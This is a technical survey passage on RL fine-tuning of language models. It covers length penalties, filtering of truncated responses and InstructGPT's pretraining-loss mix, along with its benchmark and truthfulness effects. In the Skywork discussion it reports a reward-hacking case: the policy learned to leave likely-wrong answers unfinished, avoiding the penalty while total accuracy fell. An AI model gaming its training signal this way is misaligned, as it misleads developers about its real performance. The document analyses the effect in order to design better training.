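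Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $L_{\max}$ is the limit of 20,480 tokens, and $L_{\text{buffer}}$ is the last 4,096 tokens before it, over which the penalty grows. A response of 16,384 tokens loses nothing, one of 18,432 loses 0.5 and one at the limit loses 1. The program subtracts this loss from a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. A flat penalty would leave an answer just inside the limit untouched but apply the full penalty to one slightly over it. The gradual penalty gives the policy a reason to shorten its answers before they reach the limit.

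The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on the 2024 AIME. Ordinary GRPO scored 30%, and filtering raised this to 36%. Another change brought the score to 38%, and the length penalty then raised it to 41%. The researchers added each change on top of the previous ones, so the gain from each might have been different if they had added them in another order.

They also found that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, which GRPO penalized too weakly. GRPO averages the loss within each response first, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point to the score, but it made training more stable and made response length grow in a healthier way.

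Later tests of filtering have had conflicting results. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a response limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off roughly 40% of its responses at first. An unfinished response scored 0, so training accuracy was the share of responses that finished multiplied by the accuracy of those responses. For example, if 60% finish and half of those are right, training accuracy is 30%. If 90% finish, it rises to 40.5%, even if only 45% of those are right. In the first 100 steps, the model similarly raised its training accuracy mainly by finishing more often, while the accuracy of its finished responses fell sharply.

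The Skywork researchers then tried leaving truncated responses out of both the loss and the group average. Finished answers became more accurate, but the share of truncated responses rose steadily and total accuracy fell. They considered this a form of reward hacking. The incentive resembles the one on the harder prompt above. When the policy is likely to be wrong, it does better by not finishing, because a finished wrong answer gets a negative advantage and an unfinished one gets zero.

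With a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time, the filtered and unfiltered models had the same AIME accuracy. The researchers therefore kept the zero score for unfinished responses. This score had also shortened the model's average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 without reducing accuracy. *PAEC* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a limit of 3,072 tokens truncated about a tenth of responses at first and far fewer later, as the policy adapted to the limit.

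Filtering out truncated responses seems to help more when those responses are reasonable but unfinished. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that filtering helped 8-billion-parameter Qwen models at a limit of 8,000 tokens but much less at 20,000. At the lower limit, many truncated responses were reasonable and just needed more tokens. At the higher one, they more often repeated text or failed to end, so there is little reason to spare them a penalty. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) likewise found that training went better without filtering once the limit reached 32,000 tokens. *DAPO* is hard to fit into this pattern because filtering helped there at 20,480 tokens.

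*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* also contains the most direct evidence on repetition. In instruction-tuned models, the share of overlong responses that kept repeating without ending grew during training. With filtering, the share was much lower and stayed low. The researchers think that penalising truncated responses gives the model a misleading signal about when an answer is complete.

That explanation is doubtful, because penalizing a truncated response lowers the probability of continuing at each position, which should make stopping more likely. The statistic also measures only the share of overlong responses that loop. If filtering lets more long but sensible answers reach the limit, as the Skywork result suggests it can, that share would fall even if the number of loops stayed the same.

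A compromise is to filter selectively. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which deals with coding models, exempts a response at the length limit from the penalty only if, among other conditions, its answer is not incorrect and it does not repeat itself. Filtering every truncated response made performance climb quickly and then drop. Selective filtering was more stable than filtering all of them or none, and ended with better performance. *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from either of DAPO's treatments on CountDown, a number puzzle. Filtering produced the longest responses, while the length penalty produced the shortest, which the researchers thought left the model too little room to explore.

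Another approach is to use a scorer that can score unfinished responses. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes the reward from a frozen value model of this kind and applies it at the last token, whether or not the response finished. For 310 training steps, about half the responses in each batch hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing. Average accuracy on held-out problems was still 47.6%, compared with 46.6% for ordinary PPO with the same limit and 48.3% for PPO with a 5,120-token limit.

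The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that cutting responses short is safe only when the training signal does not depend on how they end. The usual RLHF reward model's score does depend on the ending. Leaving truncated responses out of the loss would avoid inventing a score for them, but the Skywork experiment suggests that the policy might then stop finishing its answers to difficult prompts. Penalizing truncated responses with a score below the range for finished ones avoids this problem.

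### Whether pretraining text could teach a model to finish

Adding pretraining text to PPO could in principle help the model end its responses properly. Developers often end each document in that text with an end-of-text token, which the next-token loss trains the model to predict.

Pretraining text probably teaches the policy little about when to end a response. A 1,000-token web page contains only one end-of-text token, the same number as a 50-token demonstration. The demonstration's token also shows where an answer to a prompt ends, which the policy needs to know, rather than where a web page ends. Most pretraining text teaches the model to continue after a full stop, so mixing in a lot of it could even make short answers run on.

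Few experiments have tested whether mixing in pretraining text has either effect. A suitable experiment would train the same SFT model with and without pretraining text, keep the length limit and the penalty for unfinished responses the same, and compare how many responses reach the limit. It should also check that both policies write answers of similar length before reaching the limit, because a policy that writes less will reach it less often even if it has not learned to stop.

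## How pretraining loss is added to the PPO objective

Ouyang and colleagues added pretraining text to PPO because they wanted to recover the benchmark scores that fell during PPO training. They did not add it to teach the policy when to stop, and it may teach little about that. Their method trains the policy simultaneously on its own scored responses and on passages from GPT-3's pretraining data.

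### The objective and its third term

The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big]\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first expectation contains the reward model's score and the KL penalty. In the third term, which is new, $z$ is a passage drawn from the pretraining data $D_{\text{pretrain}}$, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives plain PPO.

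As with a response, the log-probability of a passage is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(z) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

The pretraining term is the log-likelihood of a passage of pretraining text, the same quantity that pretraining maximises. It involves no prompt, response or score. The reward model and the value model never process the passage, and PPO's clipping does not apply to this term.

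The two kinds of training have similar gradients. At the start of an update, when every probability ratio is still 1, a response and a passage contribute

$$\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \gamma \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

The pretraining term therefore treats every token in the passage as if it had an advantage of $\gamma$. But these tokens come from the pretraining data rather than the policy's samples, so they keep appearing in updates no matter how improbable the policy makes them.

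The push from each token also depends on how badly the policy predicts it. A language model computes probabilities from a raw score for each possible token. The gradient pushes the correct token's score up by one minus its probability, which is 0.05 for a token given 95% and 0.95 for a token given 5%, and pushes the other tokens' scores down. Over many passages, these pushes cancel out wherever the policy's predictions match the frequencies in the text. The term should therefore have little average effect on a policy that still predicts web pages well, and a stronger effect if PPO makes those predictions worse.

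Zheng and colleagues' formula adds the pretraining term to PPO's clipped objective instead of to the reward. The method is the same, because in practice PPO maximizes the first expectation by optimizing the clipped objective. Their version is safer to follow when writing code, because a program that added the passage's log-probability to the reward would give each response a bonus or penalty unrelated to its content.

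### One round of training

Ouyang and colleagues combined the two gradients before each update:

1. The policy writes 512 responses. The program scores them, subtracts the KL penalty with $\beta = 0.02$ and computes the advantages.
2. The program splits the responses at random into eight minibatches of 64.
3. For one minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient and stores it.
4. It computes the next-token gradient on randomly drawn pretraining passages, multiplies this by $\gamma = 27.8$ and adds it to the stored gradient.
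5. It updates the policy once with the sum, then moves on to the next minibatch.

InstructGPT used eight pretraining passages for every response, so each minibatch had 64 responses and 512 passages. A full run of 256,000 responses therefore took 4,000 updates and used about 2 million passages. If each passage filled the model's context of roughly 2,000 tokens, the passages contained about 4 billion tokens in total. There were far fewer responses, each limited to 1,000 tokens, so the policy probably trained mostly on pretraining text.

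The researchers used Adam, an optimiser that divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the updates stay roughly the same size even with a coefficient of 27.8. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets how much each of the two gradients contributes to an update, so raising it leaves less of the update for increasing the reward. This works because the program adds the gradients before Adam processes them. If each had its own Adam optimiser and its own update, $\gamma$ would largely cancel out.

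Ouyang and colleagues also mixed pretraining data into the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage before PPO. They trained their SFT baseline on the demonstrations for 16 epochs (passes through the data), but started PPO from a different model, trained for only two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in. They chose this model's learning rate for low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. They also tried one epoch, and mixes of 0% and 50%. Only the 10% mix stood out in human ratings, although the final PPO models did not seem very sensitive to the choice.

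The plain PPO models started from this same model, which was also the reference for the KL penalty. Comparing plain PPO with PPO-ptx therefore tests the effect of adding pretraining text during PPO, not the effect of leaving it out of all training after pretraining. Comparisons with the 16-epoch baseline are harder to interpret because its supervised fine-tuning was also different.

### Why 27.8 does not carry over to other code

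The balance between the two gradients depends on whether the program averages the loss over tokens or sums it within each text and then averages over texts. For 100-token responses and 2,000-token pretraining passages, the table shows the total weight on pretraining tokens divided by the total weight on response tokens, before counting the advantages.

| Treatment of tokens | Relative weight at $\gamma = 27.8$ | $\gamma$ needed for a relative weight of 27.8 |
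|---|---|---|
| Averages both losses | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Sums both losses | 556 | 1.39 |
| Sums the PPO loss, averages the pretraining loss | 0.278 | 2,780 |

The same coefficient can make pretraining text dominate the update or barely affect it, depending on whether log-probabilities are summed or averaged over tokens. The published formula sums over the whole passage, but the code may have used an average. Suppose a 2,000-token passage has a loss of 2.5 nats per token, an invented but plausible figure. Its log-probability is then −5,000, and multiplying by the coefficient of 27.8 gives −139,000, compared with rewards of a few points. A gap this large makes an average more likely, although the size of a loss is not the size of its gradient.

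The number of passages can also change the weight of the pretraining loss. If the program sums the loss over passages, using eight times as many gives them eight times the weight. If it averages the loss, using more passages only makes the gradient less noisy. With 512 independent passages instead of 64, the random error is about 2.8 times smaller.

The size of PPO's gradient depends on the scale of the advantages. If raw advantages have a standard deviation of 0.2, normalising them to 1 makes the PPO gradient five times as large, so the pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ must also be five times as large to keep the same balance between the two losses. Without normalisation, this balance can change during a run. If the advantages shrink once the reward levels off, a fixed $\gamma$ gives pretraining text a growing share of each update.

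The open-source library *OpenRLHF* includes a pretraining loss among its measures for stabilising PPO, "tuned based on a relative scale of the policy loss". A relative setting makes more sense than a fixed number, but comparing the sizes of the two gradients is more reliable than comparing the values of the two losses. When the advantages are normalised and every probability ratio is 1, the average PPO loss is 0 however large its gradient is.

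Even if a library supports the pretraining loss, a given run may not use it. The OpenRLHF paper's command for training a 70-billion-parameter model supplies prompts but no pretraining text. Its "pretrain" option gives the location of the SFT model from which PPO starts, not a pretraining dataset. A run that uses the pretraining mix will have a pretraining text dataset and a loss coefficient above zero.

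### What the pretraining loss constrains

The KL penalty compares the policy with the SFT model only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts. InstructGPT's data was over 96% English, and if few prompts ask for a translation from French, the penalty rarely measures how the policy translates French. PPO can still damage that ability, because the same weights produce every kind of text. This may be why Ouyang and colleagues could not restore the lost scores by raising $\beta$, even to 100 times its usual value. A large pretraining collection covers many kinds of writing that the prompts leave out, and the pretraining loss rises if the policy starts to predict them worse.

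The two terms also measure divergence in opposite directions. The KL penalty takes its average over text that the policy writes. The pretraining loss takes its average over text that people wrote, and it can be split into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big] = H(D_{\text{pretrain}}) + \text{KL}(D_{\text{pretrain}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the data and does not depend on the policy, so reducing the loss reduces the KL divergence from the data to the policy.

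A choice between two words shows why the direction matters. Suppose the data uses each word half the time, and PPO makes the policy favour the first. At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the divergences are

$$\text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{data}) = 0.99 \log \frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{0.5} = 0.64$$

$$\text{KL}(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{policy}) = 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.01} = 1.61$$

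The gap widens as the second word becomes rarer:

| Policy's probability for the second word | KL from policy to data (nats) | KL from data to policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.000001 | 0.69 | 6.21 |

The divergence from policy to data cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Once the policy rarely produces the second word, that word contributes little to the average. At $\beta = 0.02$, dropping it completely would lower the reward by only 0.014 points. But half the data contains the second word, so the divergence from data to policy grows without limit as the policy's probability for that word approaches zero.

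Although the pretraining loss is better at keeping the policy from abandoning old kinds of text, the KL penalty is better at discouraging new ones. Suppose the policy gives nonsense words 1% of its probability at every position, while the SFT model gives them one in a million. Each ordinary word becomes 1% less probable, which raises the pretraining loss by only 0.01 nats per token if the pretraining data contains no nonsense. Yet a 500-token response would contain about five nonsense words. The KL divergence from the policy to the SFT model is about 0.08 nats per token, eight times the increase in the pretraining loss.

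In the two-word example, unlike in real training, both measures compare the policy with the same data. The pretraining loss might keep the policy's predictions varied in the middle of a news article without doing the same for its answers to users. A policy could open every answer with the same sentence and still predict web pages well. The pretraining loss could protect against such templates only indirectly, through the weights that the two tasks share.

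### Earlier mixtures of likelihood and reward

Researchers were combining next-token training with a reward several years before InstructGPT, mainly to keep a model good at the task it was learning. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model that first learned to predict human translations. The researchers then refined it with the objective

$$\alpha \times \text{log-probability of the human translation} + \text{expected reward}$$

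"Google's Neural Machine Translation System" used a reward that measured how many runs of one to four words the model's translation shared with the human one. It added the log-probability of the human translation to the objective "to further stabilize training", typically multiplied by $\alpha = 0.017$. InstructGPT's coefficient is more than 1,600 times as large, but the two systems' losses and rewards are on such different scales that the ratio does not show which relied more on human text.

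Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, give the two terms weights that add up to 1. They too describe the combination as a way to stabilise training, though they present this as an assumption. They also used extra monolingual text, after a model had generated the missing translations. This gave them more translation examples to train on, whereas InstructGPT's pretraining passages were unrelated to the prompts.

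Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, had a reason closer to the concerns about degenerate text. They used ROUGE as the reward and recognised that a model could raise its score without writing more readable summaries. They expected next-token training on human summaries to keep the language natural, so they minimised

$$L = w\,L_{\text{reward}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{likelihood}}$$

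where the weight $w$ allowed for the different sizes of the two losses. The ROUGE scores in the table are for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The human ratings come from *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), which reports them from the same work.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
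| Reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone produced the highest ROUGE score and by far the least readable summaries. Adding the likelihood loss lowered ROUGE by 1.3 points, but people rated the resulting summaries the most readable and relevant of the three training methods. This is good evidence that next-token training can keep a flawed reward from degrading the text.

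The work by Paulus and colleagues is weaker evidence for InstructGPT's method, because its likelihood loss used human summaries of the same kind of article rather than general text. The ratings also show little about repetition, because Paulus and colleagues prevented their models from writing the same three-word phrase twice in a summary and designed the attention mechanism, which selects the earlier text to use, to reduce repetition further.

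Next-token training has a weakness called exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word from correct, human-written text, but when it generates text, it has to continue from its own mistakes. The pretraining loss added to PPO has the same weakness. Few pretraining passages repeat a sentence ten times in a row, so the policy rarely learns from this loss how to stop repeating itself.

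### When the pretraining data is unavailable

Many developers start from a model whose weights are public but whose pretraining data is not. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a common substitute. The researchers began with Alpaca-7B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained it with separate models to score helpfulness and harm. They could not access the pretraining data, so they used Alpaca's fine-tuning data and replaced the third term with

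$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an instruction and $y$ is its example response, so this term continues supervised fine-tuning during PPO. The Safe RLHF paper omits the logarithm from its printed formula. Taken literally, that formula would multiply each example's gradient by the probability of the entire response, which is close to zero unless the response is very short or very predictable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) makes the same substitution and includes the logarithm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that handle both images and text, also uses a set of instructions with example responses.

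This loss can help preserve behaviors shown in the fine-tuning examples, such as answering the question, using a suitable format and writing fluently. It may also help a policy learn where to stop, if the loss includes each example's end-of-text token.

The substitute loss cannot directly protect abilities that its examples leave out. If none of the examples involves French, the loss gives no direct signal about French translation. Safe RLHF also used a maximum length of 512 tokens, so its loss could do little to preserve the handling of long documents. Safe RLHF-V presents the substitute as a way to keep reinforcement learning from affecting performance on generation tasks, but a loss on one set of instructions cannot guarantee this for other tasks.

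The fine-tuning loss used in place of the pretraining loss also overlaps with the KL penalty, since both favour behaviour learned in supervised fine-tuning. The overlap was greatest in the first of Safe RLHF's three rounds, when Alpaca was the reference model. Each later round used the previous round's policy as its reference, so only the fine-tuning loss still tied the policy directly to Alpaca. Yet Safe RLHF lowered that loss's coefficient from 8 to 2 and then to 1.

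A model trained on a small set of examples can overfit, meaning that it memorises them and predicts new text less well. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models' loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one epoch, although further training still improved human ratings. Repeating the same examples throughout PPO could make a policy overconfident in their wording. Passages drawn at random from a very large pretraining collection are much less likely to repeat.

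These coefficients are no easier to transfer than 27.8. Pandit and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 16 and add a safety loss with a weight of 20 when the average harm score in a batch exceeds a limit. Ignoring gradient sizes, the fine-tuning loss has 16 times the weight of the reinforcement learning loss in a safe batch, but less than the combined weight of the reinforcement learning and safety losses, 21, in an unsafe one. Safe RLHF avoids this particular shift by dividing the helpfulness and safety losses by the sum of their weights.

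The coefficients and formulas do not show whether the substitute loss prevents repetition. Pandit and colleagues print a Safe RLHF answer about embezzlement in which five sentences begin with "It is also". A single answer cannot show how often this happens or whether the loss made it rarer, and the fine-tuning examples may contain such phrasing. Safe RLHF's training settings also include a repetition penalty of 1.2 for sampling, which would have hidden some of the loops that a test of the loss would need to count.

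## What the pretraining mix repairs and what it costs in reward

Most of the evidence on how well the pretraining mix works comes from the InstructGPT experiments. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, each with plain PPO and with PPO-ptx, which adds the pretraining mix. They tested both versions on public benchmarks and asked labellers to judge the models' answers to customers' prompts.

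### Benchmark scores

The researchers wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it would give people a reason to keep using less aligned models that score better. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' results in few-shot tests, where the prompt includes worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
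| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about passages, and DROP questions often require comparing or adding up numbers. The F1 score measures how closely an answer's words match those of the expected answer. BLEU counts the phrases a translation shares with a human one. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

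Plain PPO scored below GPT-3 on all four benchmarks. Adding the pretraining mix recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the model with the mix scored higher than GPT-3. The SFT column is only a rough guide to the scores before PPO, because PPO started from a different model with less supervised fine-tuning.

Some abilities did not decline under plain PPO. The PPO model matched GPT-3 at 94.4% in classifying short snippets of text as positive or negative. It beat GPT-3 by 71.1% to 61.4% in judging whether a passage supports a conclusion, although that test has only 277 questions.

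The mix recovered less in zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no worked examples. On SQuADv2, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 64.3, plain PPO 43.7 and PPO-ptx 59.9. On DROP, the scores in the same order were 27.5, 13.1 and 15.2, so the mix recovered only about 15% of the drop from GPT-3. At the two smaller sizes, it made almost no difference to zero-shot SQuADv2. On DROP, the 6-billion-parameter model scored 10.6 with the mix and 12.3 without it.

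Part of the zero-shot loss may be a change in how the models phrase their answers. Suppose the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "It was people aged 25 to 44". The answer is correct and contains all the expected words, but only three of its seven words match. Its F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{3}{7} \times 1}{\tfrac{3}{7} + 1} = 0.6$$

A model trained to please labellers may prefer full sentences, while worked examples in the prompt show it that a short answer is enough. This would explain why the mix did better in few-shot tests, where phrasing matters less and more of the remaining drop in score comes from lost ability. It would also explain why the SFT model, which had no PPO training, scored only 15.8 on zero-shot DROP. Ouyang and colleagues did not separate the effect of phrasing from that of lost ability.

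HellaSwag avoids this problem because the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gives to ready-made continuations. They did something similar with CrowS-Pairs, a test of bias made of 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, the only difference is whether a hard worker is called Carl or Jerome. The researchers calculated the probability of each sentence, rescaled the two probabilities to sum to 1 and took their entropy in bits. The result is 1 if the model finds the sentences equally likely and 0 if it is certain of one of them. For the largest models, the averages were:

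| Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| Instruction to be polite and unbiased | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

On one bias test, plain PPO made the model more certain about ordinary sentences, and the mix returned its uncertainty almost exactly to GPT-3's level. The smaller models recovered in the same way. But when an instruction came before the sentence, the mix restored little or none of the lost uncertainty at any size. The mix may protect the policy's predictions on web pages more than its answers to users, which would explain this pattern. The pattern was less clear on a second bias test, which uses gendered pronouns. There the mix restored over half of the largest model's lost uncertainty even after the instruction.

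### What a lower reward means

To measure how much the mix lowers reward, Ouyang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with a range of $\gamma$ values. The performance losses on DROP and SQuADv2 disappeared once $\gamma$ reached about 20. The average reward on held-out prompts fell as $\gamma$ rose, but human ratings on a seven-point scale barely changed. The researchers chose 27.8 because it worked well at all three model sizes.

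The pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ was studied using DROP and SQuADv2, so the good results on those two benchmarks may partly reflect the choice of $\gamma$. The mix also helped on translation and HellaSwag, which are more independent checks.

Strengthening the KL penalty was a much worse way to protect the scores. In runs without the pretraining mix, raising $\beta$ as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, sharply reduced the reward and still did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2. Recovery was incomplete even though the penalty in these runs measured divergence from GPT-3, which still had the lost abilities. Using the model from which PPO started as the reference gave similar results.

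A lower reward does not necessarily mean worse answers. InstructGPT's reward models predicted only about 70% of the choices made by labellers whose judgements they had not trained on. Lowering the reward can improve the policy's answers if it has passed the peak of the over-optimisation curve, but is likely to make them worse if it has not yet reached the peak.

The flat human ratings suggest that people would not notice the reward lost to the mix, but a small decline could have gone undetected. If the mix lowered the average reward score by 0.2 points, people would prefer the plain PPO answer about 55% of the time, by the formula used to train the reward model. Distinguishing 55% from an even split with reasonable confidence takes roughly 400 comparisons. One hint of a decline came from the main evaluation, where the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had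 written for GPT-3.

It is also unclear how much of the benchmark recovery came from the policy learning less from the reward. A policy trained with the mix may move less from its starting point in the same number of updates, and stopping plain PPO early would have a similar effect. Comparing the mix with plain PPO at the same reward, or at the same KL divergence, would show what the pretraining text adds, but the InstructGPT paper does not report that comparison. Its experiments with a larger $\beta$ come closest, and they suggest that keeping the policy close to its starting point is not enough to recover the benchmark scores.

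### Training time and longer runs

With eight pretraining passages for every response, training took twice as long as without the mix. Training was faster with four, but the policy's loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run, meaning it kept getting worse at predicting ordinary text. In preliminary tests, 32 passages per response led to better human ratings but made training a few times longer. The coefficient $\gamma$ was the same in all these runs.

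Doubling the training time added little to OpenAI's total compute. Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day), while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. If the mix accounted for half of the 60, it used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. The mix is a larger share of the total for developers who download a pretrained model and only run the fine-tuning themselves.

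The mix also did not keep benchmark scores from falling during longer training. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model on 512,000 responses instead of 256,000, with three random seeds. Its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them. By then the policy had answered each training prompt about 16 times. The researchers found no benefit from training past 256,000 responses, so stopping there avoided the decline.

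### A cost in truthfulness

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack. A true answer can still be useless, so the benchmark also measures the share of answers that are both true and informative. Ouyang and colleagues tried three prompts: one with six example questions and answers, one with an instruction to answer carefully, and one with both.

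| Size and prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, examples | 0.193 | 0.524 | 0.285 |
| 6 billion, examples | 0.186 | 0.574 | 0.464 |
| 175 billion, examples | 0.251 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
| 175 billion, instruction | 0.226 | 0.382 | 0.494 |
| 175 billion, both | 0.242 | 0.588 | 0.315 |

With examples alone, plain PPO greatly improved on GPT-3. Mixing in pretraining data removed nearly three-quarters of that gain for the smallest model and about an eighth for the largest.

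When the largest model was given only the instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the mix produced more answers that were both true and informative than plain PPO did. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. Plain PPO's answers were true 87.9% of the time, but fewer than half of the true ones were informative. PPO-ptx's answers were true 81.5% of the time, and it declined to comment less often. On truth alone, the mix scored lower than plain PPO at every model size and with every prompt.

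These scores come from models trained to judge the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic judgements exaggerated the gains of their PPO models. In the human judgements they also collected, the smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3, while their other PPO models did better. The loss in truthfulness therefore looks real for the smallest model, but its size is uncertain for the others.

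Pretraining text probably contains many of the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests, and the mix trains the policy to predict them. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the mix may make undesirable behaviour more likely when the pretraining data contains it. They suggest filtering toxic passages out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions to it. A toxicity filter would not remove politely worded myths, so protecting truthfulness would require a different filter.

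### Results from other models

Zheng and colleagues also found that PPO lowered their Chinese model's score on C-Eval, and that mixing in pretraining data made the drop smaller. They published the results only as a bar chart, so the exact size of the recovery is hard to judge. C-Eval has about 13,000 multiple-choice questions covering 52 subjects and four levels of difficulty. It is a useful addition to the InstructGPT tests because it covers factual knowledge in another language.

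In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used no pretraining mix during PPO. Their small models lost performance on a wide range of benchmarks, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved in zero-shot tests and held level in few-shot tests, except on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. They suggest that larger models are less prone to forgetting what they learned earlier.

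Model size alone cannot explain why InstructGPT needed the mix. Its largest model lost the most under plain PPO, as these few-shot losses relative to GPT-3 show:

| Benchmark | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| DROP (F1) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.032 |

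The 175-billion-parameter runs may have been less well tuned. OpenAI could try only two learning rates at that size, and it used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and value model for every policy.

The two teams also chose different benchmarks. Bai and colleagues did not test translation, DROP or SQuADv2, where InstructGPT's losses were largest. Most of their tests were multiple-choice with the options listed in the prompt, a format they found helped large models and hurt small ones. But the results do conflict on HellaSwag, which both teams tested. Anthropic's large models improved on it, while OpenAI's largest declined.

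Anthropic's models were also trained on pretraining text shortly before PPO. Bai and colleagues used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a long prompt describing a helpful assistant were always present, instead of fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Half the text for this stage came from the pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. For InstructGPT, only 10% of the data at this stage was pretraining data. Nobody has tested whether that difference explains why InstructGPT needed the pretraining mix during PPO and Anthropic's models did not.

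Some of Anthropic's improvement may also come from drawing out abilities that the models already had. RLHF raised a 52-billion-parameter model's score on a test of Python programming, but giving the original code model a few good examples in its prompt did slightly better. A benchmark score can therefore rise after RLHF even if the model has learned nothing new, and such a rise could hide some forgetting.

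Bai and colleagues' result is good evidence that PPO need not damage a large model's benchmark scores, but it does not show that large models are safe from such damage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) documented forgetting across many post-training pipelines. A developer can find out whether a particular run needs the pretraining mix by testing a plain PPO model on tasks that the training prompts leave out, including some with written answers.

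### Whether the mix prevents repetition or truncation

None of these benchmarks measures degeneration. Ouyang and colleagues cut off each benchmark answer at the first line break, which would remove most of a long loop of repeated text. A model that only chooses between options cannot repeat itself. The study's labellers noted whether an answer followed the instruction, invented facts or contained violence, but their form had no category for repeated or unfinished text.

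The labellers were told to mark down rambling answers, so frequent loops should have lowered a model's ratings. They rated plain PPO and PPO-ptx about equally, which suggests that the finished plain PPO models probably had few loops for the mix to remove. This is weak evidence about runs that went wrong, because the researchers kept the versions with the highest human ratings.

The closest evidence on stability comes from the paper's tests of learning rates from 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5 on the two smaller models. Every plain PPO run above 8.05e-6 diverged, while PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the rate. The paper does not describe the text that the diverged runs produced.

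The pretraining mix may have helped simply by reducing the PPO gradient's share of each update. Lowering the learning rate also weakens PPO's effect, and plain PPO trained successfully at lower rates. A fair test would keep the PPO part of the update the same size with and without pretraining text.

The pretraining mix alone is not enough to keep answers good. In another experiment from the same paper, people rated answers from models trained with the pretraining loss and different values of the KL coefficient $\beta$. Ratings were best with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.02, and poor with no KL penalty. If training on pretraining text prevented over-optimisation by itself, removing the penalty should have done little harm. We can't tell from the ratings whether the poor answers were repetitive or bad in some other way.

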